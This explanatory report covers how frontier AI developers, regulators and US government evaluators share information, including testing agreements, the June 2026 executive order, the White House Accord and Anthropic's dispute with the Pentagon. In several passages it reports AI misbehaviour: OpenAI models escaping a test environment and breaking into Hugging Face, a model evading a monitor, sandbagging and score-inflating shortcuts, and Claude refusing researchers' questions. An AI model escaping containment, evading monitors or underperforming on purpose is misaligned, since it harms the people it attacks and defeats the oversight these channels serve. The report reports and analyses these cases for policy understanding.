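# Communication channels between frontier AI developers, regulators and government evaluators

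## Who talks to whom, and what passes between them

Frontier AI developers are companies that build AI models at or near the highest current capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments need information from developers about their models to judge the risks, and developers need information from governments about spies, criminals and foreign programmes to protect themselves. They share this information through channels, which are standing arrangements by which one party can tell another something and expect it to reach someone able to act. A chief executive's remark at a conference is therefore not a channel. Examples of channels include an agreement that lets a government body test a model before customers can use it, a law that obliges a company to notify an authority of an accident, and the line for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed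 on in September 2026.

Most of these arrangements go back to 2023. On July 21 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, which Ee and O'Brien list in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. Among other things, the companies promised to "work toward" telling governments and each other about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. This was a weak promise, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on it by counting only what they had told their peers beyond their public statements. In November Britain hosted the first global summit on AI at Bletchley Park, and the British and American governments each founded an AI safety institute. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), some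 developers also promised bodies in the British government "early or priority access" to their models. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the same year and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026.

### The parties

A developer knows what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during training and how the model did on tests that nobody outside the company has seen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that policymakers often lack all of this information, and the leading companies also run models internally that are more capable than those the public can use. But developers know little about who is targeting them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20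 industry leaders, officials and experts, describes private companies that face hostile states but have limited access to classified intelligence about them.

Government evaluators are public bodies that test AI models but do not license or fine their makers. Britain's is AISI. The US has CAISSI, which is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main contact in the US government. CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. An evaluator with access to several rivals'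 unreleased models can compare them, which none of the rivals can do, but it cannot force anyone to hand a model over. CAISSI's duties also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation, so it is not neutral in every respect, and a European official might read its findings with that in mind.

Regulators can demand information, give orders or impose penalties. The European Union and California both have rules on reporting serious incidents. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that New York's RAISE Act also provides for confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models. A regulator may therefore hold documents that an evaluator never sees. It may not be able to make much use of them, however, because some public institutions struggle to build the technical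 capacity to engage with AI research, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Security agencies hold intelligence that developers want, but they have to protect its sources, so a warning can reach a company late or without the detail its engineers need to act. In the United States, these agencies meet CAISI in a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Security Agency among its members, and gives the number of agencies as more than ten by May 2026. Evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests, so a developer that deals with CAISI is in practice also dealing with some of these agencies.

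Outside testers are mostly private companies and research groups. Scale, an AI company, published a chemistry benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026 to help agencies judge the risk of models in that field. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that it was the first from the company's partnership with the centre. Irregular, a security company, attacks and audits AI systems for developers and governments. Such a firm can learn how well several companies' defences work and what officials worry about, but it also has a commercial interest. Three of the people behind *AI Security Priorities* work for Irregular, and Gekker and colleagues disclose in the paper that several of their recommendations could enlarge the market for Irregular's services.

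### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often use "information sharing" and "incident reporting" to mean the same thing. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, tried to distinguish them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response*. The table restates its comparison in plainer words.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
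|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | All the time, ahead of any particular event | After an event, before a deadline | As soon as someone spots the event |
| Direction | Several ways at once | Normally upward, from company to authority | Varies from case to case |
| Purpose | Learning from each other, preventing harm | Letting overseers see what went wrong | Stopping the damage and repairing it |
| Actors | Developers, researchers, governments | Regulators and other supervisors | The company's own teams and whoever the event hit |

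A developer shares information when it finds a worrying new skill in a model and briefs an agency without being asked. It reports when it files a notice because California's law defines what happened as an incident. An example of response comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, which suffered an intrusion in July 2026. Its staff closed the route the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They also told law enforcement, which is reporting in a looser sense, and told the makers of commercial AI models that safety filters had blocked their investigation, which is sharing. The company did all three within about a week, and each recipient could act on what it was told in a different way.

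The Forum opposes running everything through one channel because of the incentives this would create. Suppose an engineer notices that a model went undetected by a monitor during a test, and nobody was harmed. Under a voluntary scheme, she can warn her counterparts at other companies the same afternoon. If that message also counts as notice to a regulator, lawyers first have to check whether it describes a reportable event, whether a deadline has started to run, and whether the text could be used in a penalty case. Some warnings will go out late or without useful details, and some won't be sent at all. Broad definitions of a reportable event also overwhelm the regulator with notices about trivial faults.

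This is plausible, but the Frontier Model Forum supports it only with reasoning and comparisons to other industries, and cites no AI company that held back a warning for this reason. Its members are also the firms that reporting laws bind, so they gain from narrow definitions. In slides for a NIST workshop two days later, the Forum adds that it has no part in mandatory reporting. A purely voluntary scheme also has an obvious weakness, because the company decides what is worth reporting. The argument supports keeping near-misses out of the penalty system much more than it supports telling regulators only about disasters.

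### What travels

Recipients learn the most from access to the model itself. Pre-release access lets an evaluator run its own tests and check the results itself before customers can use the model. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can measure what the model is able to do, including tasks it would normally refuse.

Test results are weaker evidence because the reader has to trust the test, and even scores that a developer reports in good faith can mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns plainly that tests can be unreliable. Models can use shortcuts to pick the right answers on multiple-choice benchmarks, which inflates their scores. They can also perform worse in tests than elsewhere, a pattern that researchers call sandbagging and have seen in experiments.

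An incident notice gives one party's account of an event, often written before that party understands what happened. Threat warnings mostly need to go the other way, from governments to companies, and the channels for them are incomplete. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre, under the Department of Homeland Security, to circulate intelligence on threats to AI security. But the plan has the centre serving infrastructure sectors that use AI, which might include power companies, and *AI Integrity* (2026) objects that this leaves out the companies that build the models. The paper calls for developers, data-centre operators and security agencies to take part in the same exchange.

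Statements of plans are the easiest thing to send. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy for a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses a serious risk that the company has not contained: "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities". This may include the model's characteristics, the evaluation results and the company's plans for reducing the risk. The list is sensible, but the evaluation marked the policy down for its "may" and "aim to", which is fair because an official reading it could not tell whether the company would ever contact the government.

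### Four ways in which channels differ

Some channels are required by law, while others, such as CAISI's agreements, are voluntary. A company can stop sharing information through a voluntary channel, which matters most when it has bad news to report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found companies had kept some earlier voluntary commitments much better than others.

A message is not believable just because the law requires it. Developers will write New York's quarterly summaries themselves, whereas CAISSI's tests, which no law compels, give the tester access to the model itself. Channels therefore differ in whether they carry statements, which the receiver must take on trust, or checkable evidence, which the receiver can test. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), called for checkable evidence, arguing that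 nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs purely on faith in institutions. How much the receiver can check also varies. An evaluator with a week's access to one version of a model learns little about the version that the company trains next.

Channels also differ in whether information flows both ways. A company that sends a formal notice to an authority may hear nothing back, so it may not learn whether a competitor saw the same attack. Under testing agreements, information can flow in both directions. NIST expects its agreements to lead developers to improve their products voluntarily, which makes sense only if developers receive the findings. A two-way exchange gives both sides a reason to continue it, because a developer that stops sharing could lose the information it gets in return.

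Finally, a channel may depend on one office's goodwill, or it may have some protection if the parties fall out. CAISI had no permanent legal standing when it signed its 2026 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. One new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days; White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. Yet Anthropic renegotiated its testing agreement with the centre in the same period, while the Pentagon was treating the company as a supply-chain risk. This is weak evidence that a channel can survive a dispute without a statute behind it.

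### Three kinds of misjudgement

A misjudgement is a false belief that one party holds about another, which may concern what the other party's models can do. A regulator who judges a developer by the model on sale will underrate the developer if it is already running a stronger one internally. Inflated benchmark scores cause the opposite error. Access to the right model can correct either mistake if the tests are good.

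Misjudgements of intention are harder to correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that if countries perceive that others are not taking comparable safety measures, they face a sharper choice between advancing their own AI and adopting measures that slow it down. Suppose two governments both intend to require testing, but each believes the other will let its companies skip it. Both may then drop the requirement. Handing over a model would do little to help, because examining it would not reveal a government's plans.

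The remaining kind concerns responsibility for an event, as in the Hugging Face intrusion. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and said it did not know which model was behind the attack. It suggested, wrongly, that the model was either a commercial one that someone had tricked out of its safeguards or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had done it, after escaping from a closed test environment during an internal evaluation, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, then said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. His company had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and it was unclear that day whether it would withdraw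 the complaint.

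## The US government's testing agreements with developers

The US government first sought information about frontier models by legally requiring companies to report it. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, imposed this requirement under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or planned to, had to describe the training to the government, say who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it protected them, and report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The company did not have to hand over the model, so the government would have little way to check the company's statements about dangerous capabilities.

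President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. By then the government had a second source of information, because in August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute had announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. These agreements were voluntary and outlasted the order. The institute, since renamed CAISI, later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well.

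NIST attributes the renegotiation to directives from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and to the AI Action Plan. Its announcement doesn't include the changed terms, so outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI and Anthropic gained or gave up. NIST says in the announcement that the agreements should help the government understand "the state of international AI competition", a different aim from checking whether a product is safe.

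Agreements have replaced the duty imposed by the 2023 order, so the government can no longer compel developers to cooperate. However, developers that take part give the government much more than the order required.

### How a test runs

A test starts when a developer gives CAISI access to a model, usually before its release. The test version often has weakened safeguards or none, because criminals may later bypass the released model's refusals.

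A developer that hands over such a version has to trust the government to keep it secure. That version will help anyone who gets hold of it, so a leak from a government computer could do more damage than a leak of the public product.

The agreements allow testing in classified environments, which matters when the questions or correct answers are secret. For example, testers checking whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon need the correct answers to grade its responses, and the government cannot show those answers to the company's engineers. Through TRAINS, the interagency taskforce, testers can draw on the Energy Department when testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons and on the National Security Agency (NSA) when testing its hacking ability.

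Testers then set the model tasks and score the results. A multiple-choice question is easy to mark, but an AI agent's work is harder because the agent takes many steps with software tools and may reach the right result by a bad route. In an interview for the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the example of an agent that books a flight. If testers check only that the booking exists, they may miss a serious mistake along the way. Kapoor said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even in cases this simple.

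The developer receives some feedback after testing. In announcing the 2024 agreements, the government said the institute planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The level of detail is less clear. After a classified test, a company might learn that its model is too good at a certain kind of attack, but not which tasks revealed this. The developer then decides what to fix and when to release the model. CAISI cannot block the release, but the agreements also provide for testing afterwards, when the developer may have changed the model again.

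### A published evaluation

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows its methods in detail, though it did not take place under any of these agreements. V4 Pro, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, so CAISI did not need the company's permission when it ran the model on cloud servers in April 2026.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The hacking benchmark has 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and find a hidden piece of text. Two of the nine benchmarks use private questions, which are useful because a model may have seen public ones in training. One is a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. The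 other is CAISI's own PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite command-line programs in a different programming language.

CAISI took some care to make the comparison fair. It committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and first reproduced one of the company's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly. On the hacking and PortBench tasks, every model used the same agent software and had the same limit of one million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write).

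CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the observed successes and failures, so a model gets a fair estimate even if its tasks were harder than another model's. CAISI then converts ability into a score, where an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a given task.

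The table gives some of the results, with two leading American models and a cheaper one, GPT-5.4 mini, for comparison.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
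| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old. CAISI put it about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro, which means its odds of solving a given task were around twelve times as high. However, V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

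Without the test, an official who had read only the company's report would have misjudged how close China was to the frontier. It is less certain why the test and the report differed. V4 Pro did well on famous public benchmarks and badly on PortBench, which fits the suspicion that developers tune their models to well-known tests. But it also did badly on hacking challenges from a university's online platform, so leaked questions are probably not the whole explanation.

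CAISI's number should also be treated with caution. The hacking score for V4 Pro is an estimate from a subset of the tasks, and outsiders cannot rerun PortBench while it stays private. CAISI is an American agency with a mandate to follow the race with China, which could have biased its finding that China is behind. Its precautions partly address this concern. On May 1, about a month before CAISI's public reports stopped, NIST promised a fuller account of PortBench and the statistical method.

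### The order of June 2, 2026

Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a separate route for models that are good at hacking. The order does not mention CAISI. It gives the work to the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) acting through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through CISA, its cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Department only has to be consulted, through the director of NIST.

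These agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director and others. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see how its model scored.

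The order also called for a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power and banking.

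The 30 days are counted back from the model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before its public release. They are also a maximum, so a developer that offered access for three days would still be within the terms of the order. Earlier drafts reportedly sought 90 days. The difference matters to testers because a long evaluation of an AI agent takes time to set up, and the developer may still be changing the model while testers work.

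Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk (the danger that someone with authorised access steals or misuses the model) and intellectual property. The order leaves the details to the framework. It also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so if an official leaked a company's secrets, the company would have to rely on a contract or some other law.

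One clause prevents this part of the order from being read as authorising a mandatory licence or permit to develop or release a model. Biden's order, by contrast, compelled companies to report. The clause limits only what officials can do under this order, so Congress could still pass a licensing law, and companies may still feel pressure to take part.

The benchmark is also narrow in scope. It concerns cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen would not be covered for that reason alone. CAISI's agreements allow for broader national security tests, and the two arrangements can overlap. A developer with a new model might deal with CAISI about biology and with the NSA about hacking, and neither the order nor NIST's announcement explains how the agencies would combine their findings.

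The order also addresses flaws in ordinary software, which AI models can now find in large numbers for both attackers and defenders. It required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days, with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators taking part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to keep parties scanning the same software from getting in each other's way, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which to repair first. Through it, a developer whose model finds a flaw in banking software can warn the people who need to fix it, and the government can tell the developer that someone is already working on it.

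White House text published in Tulsa Today's *National Cyber Director Selected* (2026) lists the clearinghouse among the administration's achievements. But in the autumn, banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies suffered outages that Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* attributes to patches for flaws AI had found. It is unclear how many of those patches went through the clearinghouse, but the outages suggest that finding flaws quickly is of limited use unless the repairs are well coordinated.

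### The framework nobody can read

An official told Stanciuc (*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026) that the White House had finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. White House staff went over it with companies in Washington on August 4. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the companies that met officials, and reports that the White House announced no agreements afterwards.

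The White House has kept the framework private, although the order does not classify it. The order does classify the benchmark and the threshold, which is defensible because a developer or foreign rival that knew the threshold could build a model to score just under it. Asked why the unclassified framework was private, an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

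Axios' *Scoop* (2026) still made some of the contents public on August 4. It reported that the government would store the models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would review each model, so that no single office had control. These measures are sensible responses to developers' fear of theft. The same report said it was unclear who would count as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could be one. This matters to Britain because the administration has asked developers to hold models back from British testers until the US has tested them.

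Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that the White House circulated a draft, collected the companies' changes and then presented the result, and that even participants were "essentially relying on memory" of it. Someone at a developer who has to decide at short notice whether to call the NSA about a new model needs to be able to look up the rules. If two companies remember them differently, the government will get different information from each.

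Companies outside the process do not know whether a model they are training will be covered, or how they might become a trusted partner with early access to another developer's model. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who warned that the government might be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. The order lets a developer ask about its own model, which helps somewhat, but a small company first has to know whom to ask and what it would be agreeing to.

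The Next Web went further and argued that secret benchmarks, an undisclosed threshold and a 30-day preview together amount to a gate that companies cannot challenge. The order contains no penalty for declining to take part, so any pressure on companies would have to be informal. Such pressure is possible, because most large developers want government business and have seen the Pentagon treat Anthropic as a supply-chain risk during a dispute. But a company that feels pushed into a voluntary scheme can still do the minimum and hand over a model for only a few days near the end of its preparations.

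Axios reported in September that the framework also has no process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model causes an incident in the real world. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, were in internal testing at OpenAI. Companies might still tell the government privately, but that would not alert other possible victims.

It is hard for outsiders to judge how useful the framework has been in practice. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on September 10. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) later wrote to the group, refusing to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration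 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Because the threshold is also secret, the public cannot check which models the NSA should have seen or what it learned from them.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the administration added another voluntary arrangement, a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence signed by the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and he ordered the federal government to adopt it. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that the companies promised "four layers of controls and audits", which include internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by the company's board. They also agreed to work to prevent their systems from hacking "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan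 Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

Trump called the Accord's standards "morally binding", but in practice the Accord mainly moves information within each company. The company hires an auditor to report on a model, and a committee of the company's own board reads the report. Neither step gives the findings to a government official, and the Associated Press noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. An outside auditor could still be useful because it may see things that an evaluator with brief access would miss, but the company can limit what the auditor sees or replace the auditor.

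CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that officials met the signatories on December 3 and set deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for catching models that reach into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls should be in place by January 31, 2027, and by the same day the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance. These deadlines give officials specific commitments to ask about and give the companies a reason to keep meeting the government. Officials also shared information with the companies at the meeting, repeating their assessment that recent AI discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

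The Accord leaves CAISSI, as the centre is now called, in an awkward position. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in the Associated Press report what role government testing would play if companies were meant to run their own evaluations and hire outside firms. One answer is that a government tester can use classified knowledge, compare several companies' unreleased models, and give a developer unwelcome findings without worrying about losing a client. But CAISSI has been short of the money and settled leadership it needs to do that work.

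### Who runs the channel

CAISI lost its new director in April 2026 after a few days, in circumstances connected to the administration's dispute with Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him, announced the May agreements and resigned in July. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Fall's resignation left federal AI oversight without a permanent head. The director of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press.

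In June the centre stopped publishing reports on how AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer can benefit from a respected tester, because a good result from an underfunded office that says nothing in public will not reassure many customers.

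Control of the centre was meanwhile moving towards the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed an October 12 report by The Information, said that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, to help manage the centre. The administration now planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

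In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is still formally part of the Commerce Department, and developers' agreements are still with the centre. But with informal reporting, a developer may not know who reads its test results or whose instructions the testers are following.

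Other offices were gaining and losing influence at the same time. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a regulator that can take companies to court. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, which the June order gave a central role, was "nowhere to be seen" in the new project.

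Cairncross's departure became public on November 19, about five weeks after the report that three testing officials would answer to him. He had put the June order into effect, and his office had written the letter refusing the framework documents. A person familiar with the change told the Wall Street Journal that he lacked the credentials for the job. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, took over in an acting capacity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*. A developer that had built working relationships with Fall and Cairncross in May would have had to start again with both offices by December.

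### Closeness or independence

There is a reasonable case for bringing the testers closer to the president. If evaluators find that a model due out next week can hack into power stations, they need to reach people who can call the company's chief executive and warn the utilities, and a small office in a standards agency may struggle to do that. Supporters quoted by the Associated Press also expect the change to give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Much of the knowledge needed to test for weapons and cyberattacks is secret anyway.

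Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. An administration in a dispute with a developer might also be tempted to use that developer's test results against it. Either fear can damage the channel even if no abuse has occurred, because a company deciding whether to hand over a model without safeguards has to consider who will see it, and a foreign government or American hospital reading the findings has to consider who approved them. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, adds that treating model safety purely as a national security matter sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

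Neither side has much direct evidence. The Associated Press report describes worries about altered findings but gives no example of an altered finding, and it mentions no budget increase with the new arrangement. The halt to public reports is better established. It came about two months after Lutnick reportedly brought in the White House officials. The timing suggests that they may have ordered the halt, but it isn't enough to show that they did.

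Publishing seems to me the wrong thing to give up for the sake of closeness, since the two do not conflict.

The DeepSeek evaluation gave outsiders enough detail to question the method without exposing any American company's secrets. The centre could keep details of hacking tests and unreleased models secret, send urgent findings straight to the White House, and still publish its methods and its results on models that anyone can download. A public record would also make it harder to rewrite a finding quietly, because readers would notice if a result did not fit the method.

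Congress could settle some of this with a statute that gives the centre a permanent director, a budget and a duty to publish, whoever is president. The statute could also make testing compulsory, but developers might then hand over only what the law requires. On October 14, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to set federal safety standards and require independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have complained that the administration defers too much to technology companies.

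## Anthropic's dispute with the US government

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent most of 2026 in a dispute with one part of the US government while working closely with others. In March the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security, and in June the Commerce Department imposed controls that took its newest models offline. In between, Anthropic briefed officials on its most capable model and met White House staff to discuss how the government could use it. The Pentagon dispute went to court, and the case made public much of what the two sides had told each other in private.

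### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these terms.

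In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The two men traded contract drafts between December and early March, and Lin found their private exchanges consistently respectful.

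The two sides were less polite in public. On January 9 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued a memo that dismissed "Utopian Idealism" and ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Amodei published a long essay the same month calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and discussed the subject in a New York Times interview in February. Unnamed sources told reporters both sides' negotiating positions.

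Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

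### The designation

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and banned any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

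The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, the Treasury stopped using it within a week, and the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

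Hegseth did not sign formal designations until March 3. He signed them under two statutes, relying on a four-page memo that Michael had finished the day before. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, that it had asked for an "approval role" in operational decisions, and that it had become hostile in the press. Yet on the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here". They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on March 9.

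### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic had to bring two cases because challenges under the two designation statutes go to different courts. In California, it challenged Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under a procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. In the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, it challenged the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA).

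In the California case, Lin temporarily blocked all three measures on March 26 but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Michael called her decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The court reasoned that the harm to Anthropic was financial and fairly contained, while a suspension would have had judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

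The final rulings also differed. On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a statute meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one.

The wording of the laws explains much of the difference. FASCSA covers manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), whereas the other law requires an "adversary". The majority therefore needed no proof of bad intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges thought the Pentagon had reasonable grounds for concern, because Claude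 had refused researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA also required malice.

The two courts also disagreed about motive, and the statutes do not explain that disagreement. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The D.C. Circuit majority saw no connection between the FASCSA order and the company's advocacy, and attributed the order to Anthropic's refusal of one contract term.

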